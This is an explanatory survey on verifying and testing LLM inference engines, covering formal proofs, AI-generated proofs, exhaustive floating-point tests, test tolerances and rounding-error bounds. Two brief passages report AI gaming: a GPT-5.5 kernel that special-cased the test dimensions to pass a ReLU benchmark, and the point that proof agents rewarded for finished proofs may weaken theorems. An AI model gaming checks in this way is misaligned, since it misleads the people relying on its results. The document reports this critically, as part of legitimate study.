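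- **Threads.** WP reasons about one thread at a time. For the matrix-vector loop, the extra argument is short, since each thread writes its own rows of the output and all of them only read the inputs. It would be much longer for llama-server, where one thread could unload the model while another was using it.
- **Vector intrinsics.** These are special functions that each correspond to a processor instruction working on several numbers at once. One of them reads eight floats, so the proof must show that all eight are in bounds, and the code needs a separate loop for leftovers when the row length isn't a multiple of eight. The verifier also needs a contract for every intrinsic the program uses.

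Optimised vector code can be much longer and have more branches than simple code that does the same job. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives figures for two versions of `strcmp`, the standard C function that compares two strings. The version in a simple library, compiled for RISC-V processors, has 14 instructions and four branches. The hand-optimised version that another library selects on a recent x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Part of the gap comes from the different processors.

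Graphics processors need their own formal models. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the company SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, to prove programs for those chips correct. Fonseca also reports that an AI agent from another company, Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large integers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. That approach would also suit an inference engine, because someone could prove the ten-line loop safe and then prove that an optimised loop accesses only the same elements.

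### A student proof for LeNet-5

In 2026, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, three students at the University of Minho in Portugal, applied deductive verification to a small but complete network. *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators* describes the work, which was a project for a course on formal methods. The network was LeNet-5, a 1998 design that takes a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit and returns ten scores, one per digit. It was stored as an ONNX file, with operators such as convolution and matrix multiplication. The students wrote ACSL contracts for nine operators and proved all 325 obligations for the whole chain, in less than a second each on average.

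Their method relies on matching contracts. If the postcondition of one operator implies the precondition of the next, the second call is safe, and the prover doesn't need to look inside either function. Much of the matching concerns shapes. For convolution and max-pooling, the students replaced fixed dimensions with a general formula. In its usual form, for one dimension, it is

output = (input + 2 · padding − dilation · (kernel − 1) − 1) / stride + 1, with the division rounded down.

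The kernel is the filter's width, the stride is how far the filter moves at each step, and a dilation above 1 spreads out the elements it reads. A filter of width 5 that moves one element at a time across a 28-element row without padding gives 24 outputs. The proof covers any valid input shape because the contracts contain the formula instead of the number 24.

Memory allocation caused the most trouble. In an earlier presentation with the same title, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro reported proving 282 of 298 obligations for an operator called Clip, which limits numbers to a range, and 287 of 299 for Where, which chooses between two tensors element by element. They attributed the unproved obligations for Where to provers timing out on `malloc`, C's function for allocating memory. In the final version, the forward function allocates nothing. It receives all 27 intermediate buffers as arguments, and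 the contracts use `\separated` to state that none of the 351 pairs of buffers overlap. This suits generated code, in which every buffer has a fixed place, but the caller must provide 27 separate blocks.

The 325 obligations also do not cover all of the LeNet-5 code. In the chain proof, each operator has a contract but no body, so the proof shows that the forward pass is memory-safe if every operator meets its contract. Sá and colleagues claim full proofs of the C code for Clip, Where and matrix multiplication, but of these, only matrix multiplication is among the operators they specified for LeNet-5. All 325 results could therefore hold even if the convolution function read past the end of its input.

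They leave for future work the arithmetic of convolution, an analysis of rounding error, further operators such as softmax, and larger networks. Their postcondition for matrix multiplication defines each output as a sum of products, but without the rounding analysis it doesn't limit how far the computed float can be from that sum. Still, this is a considerable result for a course project, because it shows that ordinary, freely available tools can handle the memory layout of a whole network once somebody has written the contracts.

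### Proofs written by language models

Writing contracts, invariants and proofs has always been the most laborious part of verification. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, a 1,000-line inference engine would take more than two person-years. The comparison is rough, since a kernel has more complicated pointers than llama2.c, and the seL4 proof covers much more than memory safety.

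Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change these economics. A language model may write an invalid proof, but the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it carefully once and then rely on it for every proof.

Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* offers early evidence of how well language models write these contracts. It describes a tool that uses a model to write memory-safety contracts for C functions in CN, a specification language similar in purpose to ACSL. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, produced acceptable contracts for 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt and for 30 within three attempts. But the tool only tested the contracts, by building memory states that satisfied each precondition, running the function on them and checking for errors. A proof would also have required loop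 invariants, which the tool didn't generate.

Estimates of how much time AI saves on proofs come mostly from companies that sell or use this kind of work. Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, had a model translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, two proof assistants (programs that check every step of a formal proof). People spent about two days on it, and the company estimates that translating by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about a payment rule that took four person-weeks in July 2025. It predicts that AI agents could now do more than 95% of such a proof, though this is a guess.

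The largest result so far came out on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, so each already had fuzzing harnesses. The project turned those tests into theorems, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains:

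1. The team takes an existing harness and compiles it, together with the library, into a program for a RISC-V processor.
2. It states a theorem about that program: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof of the theorem in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

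This worked for 239 entry points in a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs that long, but that doesn't matter if the checker and the theorem are right.

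OpenNET reports that during these attempts Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies to the repaired version and not to the one people already have installed. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove.

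Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET mentions an inference engine among the 123 libraries, and the theorem's conditions would matter a lot for one. The 64 MB limit is generous for an XML file but tight for model weights. The file for stories15M takes up about 60 MB, and larger models in 32-bit floats soon exceed the limit. The overflow in llama2.c's matrix loop needs a file of 8.6 GB or more, so a program could still contain it and satisfy a no-crash theorem for inputs under 64 MB. Raising the limit need not make the proof much longer, since an invariant covers any number of iterations. But the theorem also assumes a machine with a fixed amount of memory, which would have to increase too.

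Floating-point arithmetic should complicate a proof of memory safety only where a float can affect an address. In the matrix-vector loop, no float does, so the proof can treat every float there as an arbitrary value. The proof would need exact rules for the processor's floating-point instructions only in code like top-p sampling.

The modelled machine runs a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks the proofs don't cover. Leip quotes Anthropic as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C library. Later proofs come closer to those conditions. In October, Leip's team proved a property of full runs of an x86 program. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of Signal's messaging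 library in machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

### The proof covers only its model and its specification

Those trusted lines matter more when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. They work at Runtime Verification, which specialises in such proofs. They wrote in September, before the 123-library result, in response to an Anthropic engineer who had used Claude to formalise a software library and fix bugs in it. They welcome this way of finding bugs, but argue that it doesn't show that the code is correct, for two reasons.

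One problem is that the formal model may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in etcd, a distributed database, it returned more or less the model from the original paper on the algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading language models, formal models written this way scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. The same could easily happen with run.c. If a language model wrote a simplified version of Llama 2 with integers of unlimited size and proved that version safe, the proof would not apply to the C program, whose integers can overflow.

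The work by Anthropic and Theorem largely avoids this problem, because its theorems are about the machine instructions themselves, so nobody has to rewrite the library in another language. The theorems still rely on a model of the processor and of Linux. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this trusted part still "huge" and recommends that people always say which properties of which object they have verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an incident that supports this advice. Fuzzing a proved version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs. The proof didn't cover the runtime.

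The other reason is that the specification may not express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a tool that had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a valid theorem. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to weaken a statement instead of fixing the bug.

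An ACSL contract can fail in the same way. Suppose someone copies one of the `\separated` lines above and mistakenly writes `xout` in both places. The contract then requires a non-empty array not to overlap itself. No call can satisfy that, so every obligation inside the function becomes provable, even those for a loop that runs past the end of the array. The mistake shows up when someone tries to verify a real call to the function, because the caller can't establish the precondition. This is a good reason to verify whole programs and not only separate functions, and to be wary of a chain of contracts if nobody has verified a real program's call into it.

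This objection applies less to memory safety than to most properties, because the tool generates the proof obligations from C's rules, so nobody has to choose them. For the 239 entry points, people had also written the harnesses before anyone planned to prove anything, which left less room to choose a convenient theorem. But a harness without assertions about the output checks little more than that the library doesn't crash, so a function that returned immediately would pass. The contract for `matmul` is similarly weak, since the faulty loop that leaves out the last column would satisfy it. To rule out that loop, someone has to add a postcondition that defines the correct sum.

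## When can every input be tested, and what do other tests show?

Tests can check whether a program computes the right numbers, which a memory-safety proof doesn't show. For a few parts of an inference engine, tests can cover every possible input.

### Counting the inputs

A function of one `float` has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. At 100 million evaluations a second, a computer can test them all in about 43 seconds, so a developer can repeat the test after every change. llama2.c has a few such functions, including the exponential in softmax and the smooth non-linear function in the second half of each layer. Unlike a proof about the C source, the test runs the compiled program, so it also checks the compiler's translation of that function.

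A function of two floats has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion evaluations a second would take about 585 years. A vector of 288 floats has 2^9216 possible values, a number with 2,775 digits. Shorter formats have fewer values to test. A 16-bit number has only 65,536, so a pair of them has as many combinations as one `float`, and a test can try every pair.

Some functions receive only a tiny share of their possible inputs. When llama2.c runs stories15M, the rotation step multiplies each of 24 speeds by at most 256 positions. It takes the cosine and sine of at most 6,144 angles, so a test can check every one.

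Mathematics can also reduce the number of inputs that need testing. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) describes C code that turns a slightly wrong result into the correctly rounded one, the representable number nearest to the exact value. The test covered every binary32 number between 1 and 2, each with up to eight starting errors, for a total of at most about 67 million cases. This range is enough for reciprocals, except for extreme values, because multiplying a number by a power of two changes only its exponent.

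Even a whole network can be tested on every possible input value if it takes only one number as input. Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks to imitate a polynomial and ran each on every binary32 number from −2 to 3 to find its largest error. That range contains about 2.15 billion binary32 numbers, about half of them all, because they lie much closer together near zero.

### SoftSign on neighbouring floats

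To test whether a function of one float ever decreases, it is enough to compare its result at each float with its result at the next larger one, which takes about 2^32 comparisons. If the result never drops from one float to the next, it can't drop over a longer distance either, so the test doesn't need to cover all 2^64 pairs of inputs.

SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), fails this test between the two inputs given earlier, 15.0 and 15.00000286. Only two other floats lie between them:

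| x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign(x) in binary32 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Floats just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so 1 + x often falls halfway between two of them. The sum rounds down in the second row, which makes the quotient too large, and up in the fourth. Each step in x here raises the exact function by only about a sixteenth of the gap between neighbouring outputs, so the rounding error easily exceeds the rise. A test on random pairs would probably miss this, because two random floats are almost never so close together.

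Manino and colleagues tested many properties on every binary32 input to score automatic verifiers against known answers. They wrote 58 properties for eight functions from the C maths library, for example that the cosine never exceeds 1. They found that 42 of these hold. For ten activation functions, the non-linear functions between a network's layers, 44 of 57 properties hold.

Some failures are unavoidable. The sine should repeat after 2π, but the nearest float to 2π is about 0.00000017 too large, so its sine is about 0.00000017 instead of 0. Others come from the format's limited range. The logarithm should undo the exponential, but the exponential of 100 overflows to infinity, so the logarithm returns infinity instead of 100.

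A drop of 0.00000006 in SoftSign will rarely change a network's answer, but it invalidates any proof about the program that assumes SoftSign never decreases.

### What correct rounding adds

A test of `expf` needs a definition of the correct result. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) explains that IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic but only recommends it for functions such as the exponential. An exact exponential can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floats, and developers can't know in advance how many digits the library must compute to determine which float is nearer. For a function of one `float`, they can find out by checking every input.

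Manino and colleagues describe two libraries with different accuracy guarantees. MUSL, a C library, guarantees correct rounding for the square root, but its documentation says only that other functions should have small errors. CORE-MATH returns the correctly rounded result for its one-argument binary32 functions, using algorithms that have formal proofs. Functions with two arguments have too many inputs to test them all. For these, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) reports that CORE-MATH either returns the correctly rounded result or prints an error message when it encounters a previously unknown hard case.

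Correct rounding leaves only one acceptable answer for each input, so any two libraries that achieve it return the same bits. A specification can then require the float nearest to e^x. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a correctly rounded exponential never decreases as its input increases. A program that computes SoftSign with a correctly rounded addition and division can still return a smaller result for a larger input, because it rounds twice. A library function that returned the float nearest to the exact SoftSign would never decrease.

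Rounding a correctly rounded result again can also make it wrong. In decimal, 1.4546 rounds to 1.455 and then to 1.46, although 1.45 is nearer to the original. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) reports that rounding CORE-MATH's 32-bit sine results to 31 bits gives wrong answers for more than 200 million inputs. Engines that compute in binary32 and store results in 16 bits also round twice.

The major libraries are moving towards correct rounding. *RLIBM-32* (2021) found that neither GNU's nor Intel's binary32 functions were correctly rounded for all inputs. Zimmermann's *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (2025) reports that GNU's library had 31 correctly rounded binary32 functions by September 2025. Zimmermann's 2026 work of the same title reports that GNU and the compiler project LLVM have added more correctly rounded functions, and that Intel offers some as an option. LLVM tests its functions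 against CORE-MATH or MPFR, a library that computes to any chosen number of digits.

For now, an engine's logits may differ slightly between a machine with musl and one with the GNU C library, or before and after a system update. An exhaustive test's result therefore holds only for the library version tested.

### 8-bit integers

Many quantised engines store both the weights and the inputs to each matrix product as 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127. Integer addition has no rounding error, so the sum is the same in any order as long as nothing overflows. A test can therefore check that a hand-tuned routine gives exactly the same result as the simple loop, and any difference is a bug.

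Overflow in a 32-bit total is easy to rule out. The largest possible product of two signed 8-bit integers is −128 × −128 = 16,384, and a signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647. A sum of 131,071 such products is at most 2,147,467,264, which fits, but one more product could bring the total to 2^31, which is one too large. Rows in language models are much shorter. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 has a feed-forward width of 13,824, so the total can't exceed 226,492,416.

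This bound assumes that the routine keeps the whole sum in 32 bits. A faster routine might first add two products in 16 bits, where the maximum is 32,767. If all four inputs are −128, each product is 16,384 and their sum is 32,768, which overflows. This is the only one of the 2^32 input combinations that does. A random test would probably miss it, but testing every combination takes less than a minute.

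Such engines still use floating point. Each block of integers usually has a floating-point scale, and the engine combines the blocks' results as floats. Rounding the weights to 8 bits also changes the model, and checking that two integer routines match exactly doesn't measure that change.

### How a tolerance hides a bug

Most of an engine has far too many inputs for exhaustive testing. Developers instead choose some inputs and compare the results with a reference implementation, often the PyTorch version of the same network. Two correct programs may add numbers in different orders, so the test has to accept small differences. A common rule is to accept an output if every element satisfies

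|result − reference| ≤ a + r · |reference|,

where a and r are tolerances chosen by the tester.

The same allowance can hide a real mistake. Suppose the normalisation step in llama2.c leaves out the last element when it sums the squares, but still divides by the full length. The test uses random inputs between 0 and 1, tolerances of 0.001, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length used in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. For simplicity, all normalisation weights are 1.

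The average square is about 1/3, and the missing element lowers it by at most 1/4,096, so the outputs are too large by at most about 0.04%. The largest output is about 1.7, which makes the error at most about 0.0006. The test's tolerance is at least 0.001, so the faulty code passes on almost every random input of this kind.

In use, the engine might receive a vector with 64 in the last position and 1 everywhere else. The correct average square is about 2, but the faulty code computes about 1, so nearly all the outputs are about 1 instead of 0.71.

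With tolerances of 0.0001, the faulty code would still pass about two random tests in three. A well-chosen input is much better at exposing the bug. If the last element is 1 and all the others are 0, the last output should be about 63, but the faulty code returns about 316.

### Generated kernels that passed their tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in code that language models wrote for KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task requires a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) that computes the same function as a given piece of PyTorch code. The standard test typically draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. The study repeated this test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. For 35 of the tasks, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed one of these variants.

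One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. The standard inputs contained no negative numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever the array had the dimensions used in the test. The benchmark rated it 374 times faster than PyTorch, but the kernel failed on negative inputs.

Another of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it inaccurate. For example, the variance of 4,096 and 4,098 is 1. The average of their squares is 16,785,410, which binary32 can represent. The square of their average is 16,785,409, but binary32 has only even integers in this range, so the result rounds to 16,785,408 and the subtraction gives 2. In the kernel, the error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs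 but reached 0.236 when they were three times as large.

A kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 also passed all the variants. It was supposed to average a loss over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions, in which each column had a target of 1 or −1. The loss for each prediction is 1 minus the prediction times its target, or 0 if that is negative. The kernel looked up each target by row number instead of column number. With random predictions and targets, this mistake typically changes the average by about 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance. Two language models that reviewed the code noticed it. A test in which every prediction equals its column's target would also have found it, because the correct loss is then 0 and this kernel returns about 1.

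Stricter tolerances also reject good code. Zhang and colleagues loosened the benchmark's tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.001 because adding a million numbers in a different order can by itself cause an error above 0.0001. At the stricter setting, GPT-5.5's success rate on single-operation tasks falls from 99% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to harmless reordering, but without a proved bound on the rounding error, it is hard to be sure that reordering explains any particular kernel's failure.

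Random tests also tend to miss special values. Browne and colleagues tried to prove that generated kernels match PyTorch exactly, and some of the proofs failed because of such values. One version of ReLU, `y < 0 ? 0 : y`, returns −0 when the input is −0, whereas the reference returns +0. A test of all 2^32 inputs includes −0, but it would miss the difference if it compared results with C's `==`, which treats the two zeros as equal. The test has to compare the bits instead, and handle NaN separately.

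Another kernel found the largest score in softmax with `fmaxf`, which ignores a NaN if the other argument is a number, while the reference passes the NaN on. The difference is probably harmless, because the sum in softmax still includes the NaN and makes every weight NaN.

When a program runs several threads, its result can also depend on their timing, which an ordinary test doesn't control. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. The kernel can still pass every test on a particular GPU if the threads there always happen to finish in the right order. The team also tried to prove that ten kernels from popular serving software were correct. Nine proofs succeeded, and the tenth attempt revealed a previously unknown data race, an error in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory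 location first. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so the team still relies on tests to check rounding.

### Operator suites and relations between outputs

The ONNX file format for networks has an official test suite. Most of its tests run a tiny model with one operator on stored inputs and compare the outputs with stored answers. emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the company's C generator passes about 98% of the suite, roughly the same as ONNX's own reference implementation. This is good evidence that the generator interprets the operators correctly, including details such as padding and data types. But the suite contains only a few examples of each operator, and it provides little evidence about the rounding error that builds up over many layers. Users also still have to check whether their network uses an operator from one of the failed tests.

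Other tests check how outputs relate to one another, so they need no stored answers. Manino and colleagues, for example, require the weights from softmax to add up to 1. A tester can also add the same number to every score, which should leave the weights unchanged apart from rounding. If the scores are close to 0 and the tester adds 100 to each, a softmax that doesn't subtract the maximum will return NaN.

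For the matrix-vector loop, some relations hold exactly in binary32. If every element of the input vector doubles, every product and partial sum doubles too, apart from overflow and extremely small numbers, so the outputs must double bit for bit. An input vector with 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else must return exactly the matching column of the matrix. A tester can read back a 288-column matrix with 288 such vectors, and the vector with 1 in the last position will reveal a loop that skips the last column.

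These inputs don't show the order in which the loop adds. To check the order, a tester can set the weights to 1 and use the inputs 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from the earlier rounding example. Their sum depends on whether the loop adds the two ones first.

No single relation is enough. A function that always returns zero passes the doubling test, and one that returns its input unchanged never decreases.

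### Wrong answers in released engines

Bugs of this sort also reach users. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported for five engines, including llama.cpp. The earlier figure, that more than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, comes from this paper. In 121 cases, a running model gave unexpected output. Some of this output was visibly wrong, with 37 reports describing garbled characters and 20 describing meaningless text. In 17 others, the only sign was that the output differed between settings or systems that should have agreed. Plausible but slightly worse answers are harder to notice, so they are probably underreported.

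*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases of such silent errors from the serving systems vLLM and SGLang. It attributes 19.4% to numerical precision alone and another 24.5% to faulty kernels. One numerical error came from a running total in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Repeatedly adding 1 can't take such a total past 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

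In another case, vLLM applied a restricted form of attention to every layer of Google's Gemma 3, although only some layers should use it. The model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%. There was no error message, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong place.

Ekka, their tool, finds such errors by comparing each component of an engine with the same component in a reference implementation. It doesn't use a fixed tolerance. It runs the reference once in the usual low precision and once in full precision, and calculates

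error ratio = |engine − full-precision reference| / |low-precision reference − full-precision reference|,

where the bars stand for the length of the difference between two vectors, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the engine is about as inaccurate as the reference is at the same precision. In their tests, at least 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less, while those of faulty components ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094. Ekka flags a lasting rise above 1.5.

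On 17 known bugs, the test identified the faulty component on the first attempt 80% of the time. It also found the causes of four unresolved errors, and developers confirmed those causes. The test is more principled than a fixed tolerance of 0.001 because its allowance adapts to the component and number format. But the threshold of 1.5 comes from observation, and nobody has proved that a correct component must stay below it.

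## How far can the computed result lie from the exact one?

A comparison with a reference implementation measures an engine's error only on the tested inputs. Rounding error analysis bounds the error for every input by tracking the error of each operation through to the result.

### The standard model

The analysis starts from one assumption about the hardware. If a and b are floating-point numbers and op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

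fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here fl means "the computed value of", and u is the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest number can cause. In binary32, u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. For example, when 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216, δ is −1/16,777,217, which is just below u in magnitude.

The model fails at both ends of the number range. If the result overflows to infinity, no small δ can describe the error. Below 2^−126, binary32 numbers are evenly spaced, so the relative error can reach 100%. The product of 10^−30 with itself, for instance, rounds to 0. Kellison, Appel and colleagues, in *LAProof*, a library of computer-checked proofs about matrix arithmetic, therefore add a term for this underflow:

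fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ) + ε, where |ε| ≤ 2^−150 in binary32.

At most one of δ and ε differs from zero, and ε is always zero for addition and subtraction. Over 4,096 products, the ε terms add up to at most about 3 × 10^−42. This is negligible in practice, but a formal proof has to include it.

### The error of one dot product

Each output of the matrix-vector loop is a dot product, the sum of the products w_i · x_i. With three terms, the loop computes

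((w1·x1(1 + a1) + w2·x2(1 + a2))(1 + b2) + w3·x3(1 + a3))(1 + b3),

where each a is the rounding error of a product and each b that of an addition. The first addition, to zero, is exact. Multiplying out the brackets gives w1·x1 three error factors, (1 + a1)(1 + b2)(1 + b3). The second product also has three, and the last has two. In a sum of n products, none has more than n.

The product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)^n − 1. Expanding the power gives terms no larger than nu, (nu)^2, (nu)^3 and so on. If nu is less than 1, these add up to at most

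g = nu / (1 − nu).

Without overflow or underflow, the computed dot product therefore satisfies

|computed − exact| ≤ g · (|w1·x1| + |w2·x2| + … + |wn·xn|).

*TAO* (2025) derives the bound for a plain sum in the same way. For rows of 4,096 weights in binary32, nu is 2^12 × 2^−24 = 2^−12 and g is about 0.000244, so the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum of the magnitudes.

Suppose the engine instead rounds every product and running total to binary16, the 16-bit IEEE format, where u is 2^−11. Now nu = 2, so the series no longer converges and the bound does not apply. The expression (1 + u)^n − 1 still gives a valid limit on the error, but that limit is about 6.4 times the sum of the magnitudes, whereas a program that always returned 0 would be off by at most that sum.

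Large errors do occur in this format. If all 4,096 products are 1, the running total stops growing at 2,048, much as the bfloat16 total described earlier stops at 256, and the result is half what it should be. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is for engines to keep the running totals in a wider format than the numbers they multiply, which may be stored in very few bits.

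### Cancellation

The bound depends on the sum of the magnitudes, which can be far larger than the result. If the three products are 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, the exact sum is 1, but the computed sum is 0 because the first addition rounds away the 1. The error is 0.000003% of the sum of the magnitudes but 100% of the exact sum.

No single operation in this example went badly wrong. The final subtraction is exact, but it cancels the large numbers and leaves only the earlier rounding error. The condition number of the dot product is the sum of the products' magnitudes divided by the magnitude of the exact result. It measures how far small relative changes in the weights can shift the result, relative to its size. If all the products have the same sign, the condition number is 1 and the result is accurate. In this example, it is about 34 million.

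Trained weights have both signs, so some cancellation is normal. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, 2025) note that for random weights with mean zero, the condition number grows at least in proportion to √n, and it can be much larger when an output is close to zero. A large relative error in a tiny output may do no harm if the next step adds that output to a larger number.

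### Why typical errors are smaller

To reach the worst case, nearly every rounding error would have to be as large as possible and push the result in the same direction. Errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. If each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the limit on n combined error factors falls from about nu to about

λ · √n · u,

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). The tester chooses λ, and a larger value makes the limit looser but more certain. For a dot product of 4,096 terms and λ = 6, the chance that any term breaks the limit is at most about one in 8,000.

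The order of the additions also matters. An engine that keeps eight partial sums and then adds them in pairs puts each product through at most 515 roundings instead of 4,096. The faster version of the loop therefore has a better worst-case bound than the simple one. These are the limits for 4,096 products, as a fraction of the sum of the magnitudes:

| Format of products and totals | Worst case, one running total | Worst case, eight partial sums | Probable limit, one running total (λ = 6) |
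|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 0.000244 | 0.000031 | 0.000023 |
| binary16 | none below 1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Ordinary rounding does not always satisfy the assumption behind the last column. When a binary16 total stops growing at 2,048, every later error has the same sign, and the final error of 50% is well above the "probable" 21%. The assumption holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is right. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) uses that property to get a √n bound for the layers of a small GPT-2.

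When the weights also average zero, the running total stays small, and so do its rounding errors. Beuzeville and colleagues show that a constant of about 2.5 can then replace √n, however long the row is.

### Choosing a test tolerance

These bounds also help set the tolerances from the previous section. If two correct programs add the same products in different orders, each result differs from the exact one by at most g times the sum of the products' magnitudes. The two results can therefore differ from each other by at most twice that amount, and any larger difference is a bug. This holds for every order of addition, including one that a compiler chose. For a sum of a million numbers in binary32, however, g is about 6%, which is far too loose to show whether reordering explains an error of 0.0001.

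A tolerance based on error analysis doesn't make up for a poor choice of test inputs. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, audited the five fastest entries in a competition for GPU code that splits a matrix into two simpler factors. All five had passed every test, using a tolerance that grew with the size of the matrix, as is standard. Fountoulakis and colleagues kept the tolerance and generated 1,050 new test cases with the organisers' program. The winner failed 155 of them, and the others failed between 3 and 357. NVIDIA's much slower routine failed none.

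### Error growth through the layers

A layer passes on the error in its input and adds its own rounding error. If every input element is wrong by at most E, a dot product can be wrong by up to E times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in its row, plus the rounding error from computing it.

Take a simple network in which every layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, every weight is 1/64 or −1/64, and the activation function is tanh. The absolute weights in each row add up to 64. Tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the network's inputs do too, and the rounding inside tanh is negligible, each layer adds at most 0.000244 × 64, or about 0.016. The limits are then:

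- after one layer, 0.016
- after two layers, 64 × 0.016 + 0.016, or about 1.02
- after three layers, about 65.

No two numbers between −1 and 1 differ by more than 2, so the third limit is useless.

The factor of 64 assumes the worst case, in which the signs of the errors and weights line up so that all their products add together. If the signs are random, an error of typical size E in each of the 4,096 inputs shifts the output by about √4,096 × E/64 = E. A typical error therefore stays about the same size from layer to layer, even though the worst-case bound grows 64-fold at each one.

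Some features of transformers, the type of network that llama2.c runs, help to limit the error. Each half of a layer adds its result to the vector `x` instead of replacing it. Normalisation is also accurate, because it adds up squares, which can't cancel. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that the relative error of each normalised output is at most about g/2 plus 3.5u, or 0.012% for a vector of 4,096 numbers. If tests used this limit as their tolerance and compared results with a 64-bit reference, the faulty normalisation code described earlier, which leaves out the last element, would fail about two random tests in five instead of almost none.

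For the whole transformer, Budzinskiy and colleagues obtain a rule of the form

error after a block ≤ (1 + c) · error before it + new error,

where a block is half a layer. The number c grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as `x` gets larger, because normalisation divides by the size of `x`. If `x` doesn't grow from layer to layer, the bound rises exponentially with depth. If `x` grows steadily in one direction, the bound rises only as a power of the depth, but that power can be large. In a model with 32 layers, and so 64 blocks, a c of only 1 would let an initial error of 2^−24 grow to 2^40, or about a trillion.

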